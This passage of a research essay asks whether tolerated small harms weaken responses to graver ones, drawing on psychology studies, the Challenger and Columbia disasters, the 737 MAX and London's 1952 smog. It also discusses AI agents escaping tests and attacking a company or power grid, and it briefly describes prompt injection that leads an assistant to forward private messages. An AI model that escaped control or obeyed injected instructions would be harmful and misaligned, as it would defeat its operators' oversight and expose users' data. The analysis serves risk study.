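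Munzert and colleagues also randomised whether people answered questions about free speech before or after seeing the posts. Those who saw the posts first were about 8 percentage points less likely to agree that people should be free to express unpopular opinions that others find deeply offensive. Their support for an internet without government censorship was about 4 points lower, but this difference came only from the German participants. A Bayesian analysis of the combined sample leaned towards no effect on that question. The effects were small by the usual standards, with standardised sizes below 0.25.

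The setting probably contributed to this result. Participants were playing a moderator, whose job is to take action, and the exposure lasted only minutes. Outside the experiment, people who said they had been targets or witnesses of online hate were not clearly more or less in favour of sanctions. Still, the result undermines an inference behind much of the warning-shot debate, that people who are less shocked by a harm also want less done about it. A person can be less shocked by the eighth case than by the first but more convinced that somebody should deal with it, because eight cases look like a pattern. Evidence that the public is no longer outraged by AI fraud would therefore not be enough to show that it no longer wants rules.

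Repetition could also weaken demand for action by making a harm look normal, regardless of how people feel about it. *Media of Contempt* (Soral, Liu and Bilewicz, 2020) reports a Polish survey with two rounds six months apart, in which frequent social media users saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal than people who got their news from traditional media did. Pillai and colleagues found that repeated wrongdoings seemed less unusual to participants, but lower anger explained about four times as much of the moral repetition effect as this change in perception did. Effron's own tests of the normality explanation gave mixed results.

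### Weather that people stop mentioning

Laboratory studies last minutes and the text-message experiment lasted two weeks, but the claim about AI concerns changes over years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied changes over years in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They took 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county and week. They compared each week's temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990, and used differences between counties' recent temperature histories to estimate how people's reaction to unusual temperatures changed with repeated exposure.

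People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in a cold season or unusually hot in a hot and humid one. If the same anomaly came back year after year, the extra posts disappeared. This took about five years in the cold-weather data, where the estimates are more precise. People seemed to judge the weather by what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier.

Unusual temperatures still lowered people's mood after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on them. Moore and colleagues found this by using software to score the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. If people had stopped remarking on the cold because they had adapted to it, for example by buying warmer coats, it should also have stopped lowering their mood.

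That is the best evidence here that a population can normalise a harm over years, and it fits AI fraud rather well. Newspapers may cover voice cloning less while its victims' losses stay as high as ever. The evidence also shows how a slow escalation could escape notice. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate to high-emissions climate projections and found that about a quarter of the years in this century would seem cooler than expected, despite severe warming, because the temperatures people consider normal would keep rising. If AI-assisted attacks on utilities grew a little worse each year, people might likewise compare each attack only with the last few.

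A three-day blackout in a country that had known only fraud and data theft would be a different case, because it would be far above any recent baseline. Moore and colleagues expect storms, floods and wildfires to be less prone to normalisation than average temperatures. They also measured how much people talked, rather than what they wanted from their governments. In a preliminary analysis, belief in climate change was higher in counties that were warm relative to recent years, even after allowing for longer-term warming. This suggests a possible link between what people find remarkable and what they believe, but provides little evidence about policy.

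### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although the calculated risk was the same for everyone.

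The opposite reaction is also possible. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm to study when near misses lead to complacency or to action. People who saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. A small change in the story could be enough to change the reaction, such as saying that a tree fell on a neighbour's car instead of saying that the storm left the street undamaged.

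Some of the complacency is reasonable. Suppose an official thinks an escaped AI agent has either a 20 per cent or a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and considers the two equally likely. If ten agents escape without causing a disaster, the official should lower the probability that the 20 per cent figure is right from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. People make the mistake Dillon and Tinsley describe when they feel safer even though the statistical risk has not changed. Ten harmless escapes by this year's AI agents are also much weaker evidence about next year's agents, which may be far more capable.

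This near-miss research applies poorly to fraud, because a family that has lost its savings to a cloned voice has suffered actual harm. It applies much better to the agent break-ins of 2026. OpenAI called the intrusion at Hugging Face a warning shot, which presents it as a narrow escape, and people become more careful when they see an event that way. Someone who stresses that the engineers contained the agents and nobody died is presenting the same event as a success. The near-miss experiments suggest that the official account of a small incident could affect the next response more than the number of incidents does.

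### Alarms without harm

Repeated harms and repeated alarms, meaning warnings about something that has not happened yet, could weaken a response for different reasons. Someone who has lived through many frauds may be tired of them but knows they are real, while someone who has heard many warnings that came to nothing has grounds to doubt the next one.

The Lemoine effect, mentioned earlier, is an argument about alarms of this kind. *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay in the same If Anyone Builds It book supplement as *Will there be warning shots?*, traces the name to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. According to the essay, the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and others rightly dismiss it because current technology does not justify it. The alarm is then hard to raise again, even once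 the technology has improved, because people have learned that only cranks worry about such things. Besides the deceptive models already mentioned, the essay lists the Bing chatbot's writing about deadly viruses and nuclear codes as a warning sign that changed nothing.

The mechanism is plausible, but the essay offers examples and no measurements. It cannot show that governments would have done more without the early alarms, as the weakening version of the claim requires. Governments may have seen no reason to act on the behaviour of weak systems, in which case the examples fit the more modest no-gain version. The word "every" is also too strong. By July 2026, the worry that an AI agent might break out of a test and attack a real company had been around for years, and many people had laughed at it. People still took it seriously once an agent had done it.

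Roughly three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the proportion varies from place to place, so researchers can test whether false alarms affect casualties. After allowing for other differences, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher.

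Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in people's reports of their own behaviour. In four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. People knew little about the ratio and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed there were more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to say they took shelter.

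The two results are hard to reconcile. Casualty records measure the outcome that matters, but places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that affect how many people die, such as housing. Surveys depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. It is also unclear how false alarms would make residents complacent if they can't tell whether their county has many of them, unless they react to a few memorable ones. On balance, the evidence suggests that false alarms can do some harm, but not that the public automatically stops listening after enough of them.

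False alarms could be a bigger problem for AI warnings than for tornado warnings. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and everyone can see whether the tornado came. Warnings about advanced AI often have no date, so a sceptic can count them as false alarms while the person who gave them still considers them open. But people who take tornado warnings seriously have to go down to the basement several times a year, while most people who hear a warning about AI have nothing in particular to do, so they can't get tired of taking precautions.

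### What an unfamiliar accident signals

People react to the size of an accident, but also to what they infer from it about future accidents, which Paul Slovic called its signal value. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he observed that a train wreck can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains and don't expect the next wreck to be far worse. A small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory, can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time but brought stricter regulation and heavy costs across the American nuclear industry.

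This is the most plausible psychological route from tolerated AI crime to a weaker response. Ten years of fraud could turn AI from an unfamiliar technology into a familiar nuisance. People would then see the power cut as they would a bad train wreck, terrible for the city but no reason to doubt the whole system. In the country without earlier AI harms, the same power cut would come from a technology whose dangers people barely knew, and they might well ask what it would do next.

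The effect of familiarity depends on which harms people are used to. From AI fraud, people learn that criminals use AI to steal, but they learn almost nothing about agents that act against their operators' wishes. A power cut caused by a gang using AI would fit what they already knew, while one caused by an agent that nobody had told to touch the substations would still be strange and could be a sign of something worse. It is therefore more plausible that tolerated harms would weaken the response to large-scale AI-assisted crime than to a loss of control, unless officials mistake one for the other.

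### From individuals to institutions

Most of these studies measured the private judgements of students, survey panellists and social media users. In Effron's experiments, the moral repetition effect disappeared when he told people to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion. At their best, ministries and courts require people to do the same. An official who must explain in writing why one intrusion deserves an investigation and another does not is better placed to resist numbing than someone scrolling through headlines. The students in the refugee experiment imagined themselves as government officials when they favoured the smaller camp, but they had no colleagues, no written criteria and no one to challenge their answers.

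Near-miss research is an exception. Dillon and Tinsley wrote about managers, and their experiments with Cronin included people with real experience of the hazards. Expertise did not remove the pattern. An engineer who has seen twenty AI agents escape without doing damage may be more relaxed about the next escape than a member of the public who has just heard of one for the first time.

Politicians also depend on public attention. Moore and colleagues point out that policy tends to advance during short windows when the public is focused on a problem. If people stop talking about a harm within five years, a government that wants to act on it will have fewer of these windows. This would slow the response to AI fraud. It would matter much less after a power cut that left a city of two million without heating for three days, because that would get everyone's attention whatever had happened before.

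Institutions also tend to act when harm passes some threshold. A small drop in outrage can decide whether they respond to an incident near that threshold, but it makes no difference for one far above it. The psychological effects are therefore most likely to weaken the response to medium-sized incidents, such as an agent shutting down one hospital's records for an afternoon. A government that didn't respond to several of these would have fewer rules and less practice when a major one came, even if it shocked everybody.

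An institution can also become more tolerant of harm without its employees growing numb to it. It can lower its standards through budgets, deadlines and meetings in which people justify each small exception by citing the previous one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. An engineer may be as worried about the tenth exception as about the first and still sign the form, because the organisation accepted the previous nine.

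## How organisations come to accept warning signs as normal

Vaughan developed the idea of normalised deviance by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. People at NASA had known for years that hot gas was burning the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but they kept launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

The process starts with an anomaly, something that should never happen if the design works. Engineers analyse it and judge it acceptable. They then compare the next anomaly with the one they accepted instead of with the original design. Eventually, people who want to stop have to show that going ahead is dangerous, whereas at first people who wanted to go ahead had to show that it was safe.

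### Burnt seals on the shuttle boosters

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described the history of the booster seals in its 1986 report. Each booster joint had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup, and neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch them. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol thought the problem was minor, and the design was not changed.

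The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, burnt 0.053 inches off a primary O-ring. Nobody reported it at the senior review before the next flight. After two rings eroded on a single flight in February 1984, Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held. NASA accepted erosion on later flights because of this margin of about 5 per cent.

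A year later, soot got past several primary rings during the coldest launch so far. Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis, but the version for NASA's top-level review was a single page that called the risk acceptable, citing the 1984 review and the backup ring. NASA had formally decided in December 1982 that nobody could count on the backup ring. Some of the damage came from NASA's leak tests, because higher test pressures blew holes in the protective putty that let hot gas reach the rings. As engineers raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent.

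In April 1985 a primary ring failed to seal at all and lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum in the latest model. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in response, which under NASA's rules barred launches until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the commission that the test was whether each new observation was "within our experience base", but every damaged ring expanded that base.

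On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, company executives and Marshall managers rejected the calls for a delay. The managers had looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings and seen no pattern. They would have seen one if they had included the flights without damage, because O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300.

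The night before Challenger's launch, engineers wanted to wait, but the poor understanding of the joint problem counted against them, even though the rule on launch constraints treated a poorly understood problem as a reason to wait. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off.

### Twenty years of foam

The shuttle also had a problem with foam insulation, which kept breaking off the large external fuel tank during launch and hitting the orbiter, the part that carries the crew. The orbiter's heat-resistant tiles were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them, and NASA's design rules prohibited any debris from coming off the critical part of the tank. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA had to replace about 300.

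The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found evidence of foam loss in pictures from 65 of the 79 missions that had them available. The shuttle programme's manager cited the handling of foam damage as an example of good risk management at NASA while the Challenger commission was still taking evidence.

NASA sorted such problems into categories. An "in-family" problem was one that engineers had already experienced, analysed and understood. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that they could not eliminate but considered tolerable. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that the problem could not endanger the crew or vehicle. Over the years managers used the last two almost interchangeably, although in principle all three are very different judgements. The table gives some of the main cases.

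| Launch | Damage | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece came off the bipod ramp, a foam wedge where the tank joins the orbiter | Declared an in-flight anomaly, then closed it after repairing the tiles |
| December 1988 | Booster debris left 707 marks and knocked off a tile | Had the crew inspect the damage in orbit, and later changed the booster material |
| June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece of ramp foam came off, and a tile had the largest area of damage yet | One office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", another said it was not a safety issue |
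| April 1993 | Foam damaged a large area of tiles | Called it "in-family" |
| November 1997 | Inspectors counted 308 hits | Tried out fixes over nine missions, then accepted the remaining risk |
| October 2002 | A 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of ramp foam dented a booster | Declined to declare an anomaly |

NASA's repair work after 1997 was a serious effort, and it reduced the damage. But managers closed the case once foam loss had fallen back to its usual level, even though that level still broke the design rules.

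### From the October strike to the loss of Columbia

In October 2002, the engineers who reviewed launch photographs recommended classifying a loss of ramp foam as an in-flight anomaly. That label required a particular part of NASA to solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. NASA had used it for every earlier loss of ramp foam that it had noticed. A board chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause. The first deadline fell after the next scheduled launch, and NASA then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later estimated that ramp foam came off on roughly one flight in ten. At that rate, flying two missions before finding the cause meant accepting a 19 per cent chance of losing ramp foam at least once more.

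At a review on 31 October, the tank project's manager argued that it was safe to fly because foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights and the ramp's design had not changed, although in fact it had. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The office had counted only the 61 flights since the previous known loss and treated the tank's two ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although the right one never had. It presumably based the 99 per cent on one loss in 122 ramps, which is 0.8 per cent. The managers at the review agreed to call the foam an accepted risk.

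Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of ramp foam hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. The board estimated the foam's volume at 1,200 cubic inches, five times that of the October piece.

The October decision had already affected Columbia's preflight review. NASA's rules did not require the review to discuss an "action", and its documents contain nothing about the October strike. Managers who might have argued about foam a few weeks earlier had no occasion to do so.

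Engineers noticed the impact the next day and at first classed it as "out-of-family". The photo analysts asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. But that afternoon, before any analysis had started, senior managers said that the strike posed no safety issue and that work on it could wait until after the holiday weekend. Standing procedures required the engineers studying the strike to become a "Tiger Team" with a defined role under the shuttle managers. Instead, they became a Debris Assessment Team and got little guidance except a date for reporting. On the Monday, someone noted in a mission log that the debris seemed similar in size to the piece that had hit a booster in October. This brought the strike closer to being treated as a familiar problem, although this time the debris had hit a wing.

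The engineers' software predicted that the foam would go deeper than the thickness of the tiles, which could have let heat burn through the orbiter's skin during re-entry. They discounted the result, partly because the software had overestimated damage in tests, though those tests had used pieces of no more than 3 cubic inches.

On 21 January Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked colleagues to look up the reasons for flying after the October strike. She had attended both meetings about that strike. She said of the damage to Columbia that "there is not much we can do about it". After reading the October slides, she emailed Dittemore that the "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Her main concern was the next mission, which NASA would have to delay if the reasons for flying with foam loss proved unsound. NASA never requested the pictures. On 1 February, hot gas entered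 the damaged wing during re-entry and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

Ham's email suggests that a precedent can weaken a response even when people don't believe in it. She thought the argument for accepting foam was bad, but the October decision still meant that nobody had to resolve the foam strike before landing. Numbness and a false sense of safety don't fully explain this effect.

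The best comparison is with December 1988, when the crew of Atlantis used a camera on a robotic arm to inspect their orbiter the day after launch. Fourteen years later, Columbia's managers faced another large debris strike and declined to look for damage. The comparison is imperfect because Columbia had no arm on that flight, so a full inspection of the wing would have required a spacewalk, and because NASA in 1988 had only just resumed flying after Challenger. But asking for pictures taken from the ground or by military systems would have been much easier than a spacewalk.

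Schedule pressure is another explanation. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which meant ten flights in less than sixteen months, and it sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. This helps explain why managers wanted the foam to be a minor problem. But they would have found it much harder to treat the foam as minor if it had not already hit the shuttle so often without killing anyone. The board thought the October decision "enabled, and perhaps even encouraged" similar reasoning in January, and several managers later said accepting it was a serious error. This is strong evidence for the weakening version of the claim as it applies to decisions inside one organisation.

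### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. Investigators later implicated MCAS, automatic flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. On 7 November the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued a directive telling pilots how to deal with an unexpected nose-down movement. The directive did not mention MCAS, according to Aerospace America (2019).

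The FAA finished a risk analysis on 3 December. It expected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a 4,800-aircraft fleet if nobody corrected the flaw, FlightGlobal reported. That is about one every two or three years, a much higher risk than Boeing or the FAA had indicated publicly, according to Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019). The FAA also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), and it let the aircraft keep flying.

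Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the total killed to 346, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House of Representatives committee that investigated, said he did not know why the FAA hadn't grounded it after its analysis. The FAA may have expected Boeing to correct the flaw soon, and thought the risk over a few months, rather than decades, was small enough to accept. At one crash every two and a half years, the chance of a crash in the 14 weeks between the analysis and the Ethiopian accident was about 10 per cent, though it would have been lower in practice because far fewer than 4,800 aircraft were flying. But even a 5 or 10 per cent chance of another crash is a lot to accept when the alternative is keeping a new aircraft on the ground.

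This is only partly a case of normalised deviance. The FAA estimated the danger of one flaw and accepted it within weeks, rather than getting used to a long series of anomalies. The case resembles the shuttle's in that the FAA left a fault in place and relied on someone to cope with it, as NASA did when it repaired tiles without stopping the foam loss. The second crash drew a much stronger response than the first, which is the opposite of what the weakening version predicts.

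### What ended the acceptance

In all three cases, the acceptance ended only after people died, despite strong internal warnings. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote to his vice-president that a seal failure could be a "catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the seals the following month and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. A ring's failure to seal that April had also contradicted the model used to justify the flights, but managers could explain it away because the backup held and nobody died.

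The Ethiopian crash was harder to explain away because the FAA had relied on crews being able to manage the fault once they had its directive, and a second crew had now failed to. Organisations can't easily keep tolerating a risk after an event that kills people and undermines the official reason for tolerating it. An AI company would face the same problem if it had dismissed earlier break-ins because its engineers always stopped the agent in time, and an agent then blacked out a city before anyone could stop it.

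An accident's effect on how an organisation treats warning signs may not last, or spread to other risks. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joints. But in March 1992, less than four years after shuttle flights resumed, it launched a mission for the first time before closing the anomaly from the previous flight's foam loss. The accident had changed how NASA treated O-rings much more than how it treated anomalies in general. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that a later expert panel made 13 recommendations for improving how the FAA assesses risk. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel.

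### Do AI developers do the same?

Johann Rehberger, who writes about AI security, argued in December 2025 that companies are coming to accept warning signs from AI as normal. He is concerned that they let language models take consequential actions even though the models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. In an attack called prompt injection, for example, an attacker can hide an instruction in an email and trick an AI assistant into forwarding private messages. Rehberger observes that things go well most of the time, so companies relax or drop human checks because "it worked last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, similarly argued that NASA had lowered its standards "because we got away with it last time".

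In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) recommended Rehberger's essay and raised a related worry that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused serious, widely reported economic harm. Both worry that people become complacent when no damage occurs, as in the near-miss experiments.

The shuttle shows how little a run of successes can prove. If foam had a 2.6 per cent chance of destroying the orbiter on each flight, NASA would still have had a 5 per cent chance of getting through 112 flights without a loss. So those flights could not rule out a risk of about one in 40. An AI assistant may complete millions of tasks, which is much better evidence about ordinary use but poor evidence about attacks, because an attacker can look for the one input that nobody has tried. As Rehberger says, organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence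 of robust security". Companies can, however, test a model against thousands of simulated attacks and correct it within days, whereas NASA could not deliberately crash orbiters to test them.

Willison describes deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards, but the shuttle history suggests that following protocols offers little protection. NASA's managers broke some rules, but they also held reviews, filed waivers and assigned actions, and through those procedures they came to accept the problems with the seals and the foam. An AI company that thoroughly reviews and signs off known problems could make the same mistake.

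To show that an AI company had come to accept warning signs as normal, investigators would need evidence of an internal warning, a decision to accept it and a later incident with the same cause. The shuttle investigators had all three because they could read the memos and question the people who wrote them. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is evidence of an incident, but it doesn't show whether managers had seen smaller escapes and accepted them. Rehberger's account of AI companies is plausible, but it remains an argument by analogy until someone documents such decisions.

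### Is it only deviance in hindsight?

A sceptic could say that people only call a decision deviant after it has gone wrong. Debris damaged the orbiter on every shuttle flight, and on nearly all of them the crew came home safely. An organisation that stopped for every anomaly would never launch anything. There was even a respectable estimate on the side of carrying on. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback put the chance of losing an orbiter to tile failure at about one in 1,000 per mission, with debris responsible for some 40 per cent of that. This implies a debris risk of one in 2,500, or less than 5 per cent over 113 flights. (Their study covered the tiles, while the foam that doomed Columbia broke a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.)

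People could recognise the warning signs at NASA without hindsight, partly because the agency had written its standards down in advance. Its rule against debris dates from the start of the programme, and foam had clearly broken that rule before Columbia was lost. Ham also called the October reasoning "lousy" while the crew was still alive. The "in-family" label required engineers to understand the problem, so an outsider could have checked it before the accident too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Findings* that NASA did not fully understand why foam came off. Accepting an anomaly is ordinary engineering when engineers understand its mechanism and have tested it, but it is a warning sign when the decision rests mainly on nothing terrible having happened yet.

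This reply works for judging individual decisions, but it doesn't establish how often such decisions end badly. Investigators study disasters, not programmes that accepted many anomalies without an accident. The shuttle cases therefore show that tolerated warnings can weaken the reaction to a graver event, but we can't use them to estimate how common this is.

### The company and the government

These cases also involve a different kind of institution from the one in the original claim. NASA tolerated the burnt seals and the foam, but other people judged NASA afterwards. The public had hardly heard of either problem, so it had not become used to them. Even within the shuttle programme, some people had not become used to the warnings because they had never received them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who decided to launch were unaware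 of the recent history of the O-rings.

The outside response to both shuttle accidents was severe, and the history of tolerated warnings seems to have made it harsher. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's management practices "were as much a cause of the accident as the foam". In the imagined power cut, a company that had accepted smaller trespasses by its agents might waste the first hours treating a substation shutdown as a familiar glitch, which would make the blackout worse. But if investigators then found years of signed exceptions, the government would probably respond more firmly than to an accident nobody could have foreseen.

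A government agency can still go through the same process if it sees the warning signs itself. When the FAA had to decide whether to ground the 737 MAX, it had already approved the plane, so grounding it would have cast doubt on its earlier judgement. An AI regulator could end up in a similar position if it received reports of every agent break-in and closed each with a note explaining why no action was necessary. After a major incident, it would have to defend those decisions, while a newly appointed commission would not.

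## How a familiar label can send a new incident to the wrong response

The misdirection version of the claim, in which a government responds strongly to the wrong thing, depends on officials mistaking a new incident for a kind they already know. Suppose that engineers in the imagined power cut find commands on their network that nobody there sent. Criminals have broken in before, so the engineers report a cyberattack to the police and the national cybersecurity agency, whose plan is to lock out the intruder, save the evidence and look for a culprit. Past attacks hit one utility at a time, so nobody warns other cities. The records showing that an AI company's agent sent the commands are on the company's servers, and police looking for a gang have no reason to ask for them. Ministers have already announced a crackdown on hackers by the time someone requests the records.

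The engineers' first guess was reasonable. If criminals were behind 99 of the last 100 intrusions and an agent acting on its own was behind one, a clue that is five times as likely with an agent raises the probability of an agent from 1 per cent to only about 5 per cent. The clue would have to be 99 times as likely with an agent to make the two explanations equally probable. But officials would be wrong to treat 5 per cent as zero, because an agent that is still running could black out a second city, and asking the few companies that run such agents to check their records would take almost no effort.

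### London's smog of 1952

Between 5 and 9 December 1952, still air trapped coal smoke over London, where it mixed with fog. Thousands of people died, but many Londoners didn't realise that the smog was a health disaster. *The Big Smoke* (Berridge and Taylor, 2005) includes the recollections of Roy Parker, who was a student at the time. He remembered stationary trains and a cancelled rugby match. His father, a train driver, was gasping for breath but insisted on cycling to work. Most of the men in the family worked on the railways and were often short of breath, and Parker thought this familiarity was the main reason he didn't connect his father's distress with the smog. This is one man's memory after fifty years, but the newspapers also missed the deaths, and wrote about transport, sport, street crime and the prize cattle that died at an agricultural show.

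Ministers treated the smog as weather. In January 1953 Norman Dodds, a Labour MP, asked when a committee of government departments had last investigated fog. According to Hansard (1953), the official record of Parliament, the housing minister, Harold Macmillan, knew of no investigation into the weather conditions that cause fog, which he believed were "generally well understood". He was not convinced that the country needed further general legislation. Dodds replied that air and rail disasters led to public inquiries although they affected fewer people. He pointed out that the American government had investigated a fog that killed 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948.

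Twenty sudden deaths in a small town were plainly abnormal, whereas London had a long history of deadly fogs. The Met Office's *The Great Smog of 1952* lists marked rises in the death rate after fogs in 1880, 1882, 1891, 1892 and 1948. Officials could have taken any of these as a warning, but Farran suggests in *The Great London Smog of 1952* that the frequency of fog made politicians complacent. She cites health minister Iain Macleod's remark that "anyone would think fog had only started in London since I became Minister".

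Evidence of the scale came late. As Parker recalled, London's chief medical officer reported 445 excess deaths after six weeks, and the government's statisticians put the number at 4,000 after ten. But the lack of figures can't explain the whole delay, because an MP was already citing 6,000 deaths in January and Macmillan resisted an inquiry until May. He had other reasons. About 12 million fireplaces could not burn smokeless fuel, which was scarce anyway, and he had promised to build 300,000 houses. Responsibility for air pollution was split between ministries, and his own had one civil servant working on it. Ministers were also not always complacent. In January, Macleod called the smog "a problem of the very greatest urgency" (Hansard, 1953). Familiarity probably explains the slow start better than it explains the months of resistance.

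Deaths stayed high after the smog cleared, and in 1954 the Ministry of Health suggested that influenza was responsible. An epidemic did arrive in January 1953, which made this plausible. But even in the week of the smog, deaths recorded as influenza were seven times the average for the previous three weeks, according to a medical officer's report in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*. A speaker quoted in Hansard's *Fog and public health* said there had been no trace of an influenza epidemic at that point. Some doctors may have written the name of a familiar illness on the death certificate.

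Bell and Davis (2001), in *Reassessment of the lethal London fog of 1952*, analysed that winter's deaths alongside hospital admissions, insurance claims and influenza reports. They later tested the influenza explanation with a colleague. Between 21 December and the end of February, Greater London had 8,275 more deaths than in the same period a year earlier. In one London general practice, about 6 per cent of patients caught influenza that winter, and over the years about 0.2 per cent of the practice's influenza patients died of it. For a population of 8.6 million, this gives

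8,600,000 × 0.06 × 0.002 ≈ 1,030 deaths.

Other estimates of the infection rate raised the number of influenza deaths to 1,400 at most. To explain the whole excess, influenza would have had to infect four times as many people and kill them at twice the rate. If air pollution caused the remaining deaths, the toll was about 12,000 instead of the 3,000 to 4,000 usually reported. Some of those people may have died from pollution in January 1953, which was also above normal, or from influenza that the smog had left them too weak to survive.

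The influenza label may therefore have hidden most of the deaths, but it cannot have delayed the government's first steps, because Macmillan agreed to an inquiry in 1953, the year before the ministry's report came out. Parker thought he gave way partly because he feared another smog the next winter, and partly because Conservative backbenchers wanted Britain to depend less on coal and its miners, which made smoke a fuel problem as well as a weather problem. The committee of inquiry, under Sir Hugh Beaver, estimated that air pollution caused about £250 million of damage a year, without counting illness or death, and that excessive smoke wasted at least another £25 million of heat. These figures gave people who had never thought of smoke as a threat to health a reason to act.

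Macmillan was still unenthusiastic. "We cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy," he wrote in November 1953. A year later an MP asked Macleod, who replied that hospitals could deal with another smog "no less effectively than in December, 1952", according to Hansard (1954). But a doctor at one London hospital remembered that in that December, patients with breathing trouble had spilled over into the surgical and obstetric wards and the mortuary had run out of space.

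The Clean Air Act became law in July 1956, three years and seven months after the smog. It banned dark smoke from chimneys, allowed local authorities to create smokeless areas and offered householders grants covering 70 per cent of the cost of converting their fireplaces. It had large gaps. It did not control sulphur fumes, and for seven years polluters could plead that they had not had time to alter their equipment. But it was a national law with penalties, and Parliament extended it in 1968. Treating the smog as ordinary fog delayed the response, but there is less evidence that it weakened the eventual law.

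### An influenza plan for a coronavirus

British officials knew that COVID-19 was not influenza, because scientists had identified a new coronavirus by January 2020, but the country had spent years preparing for influenza. The first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The country's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered one type of pandemic. The inquiry also found that a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable", according to The National's *Covid UK prepared for the wrong pandemic* (2024).

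Because the UK had planned for influenza, it had no system for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected that it could scale up quickly. Neglecting this made some sense for influenza, which usually spreads too fast for tracers to keep up, but it was a serious gap with a slower virus. South Korea, which had improved its testing after an earlier coronavirus outbreak, was better prepared. The British strategy also paid too little attention to preventing infections and to the social and economic effects of the response. The government virtually abandoned the strategy as soon as it faced the virus. On 23 March 2020, it decided to order people to stay at home, a measure that Hallett calls "hitherto unimaginable".

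Besides the influenza plan, Hallett criticised confusing lines of responsibility, poor leadership and advisers who thought too much alike, and she concluded that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. A country with these other faults might have done badly even with a good coronavirus plan. It is therefore impossible to say how many of the estimated 230,000 British deaths were due to preparing for the wrong disease.

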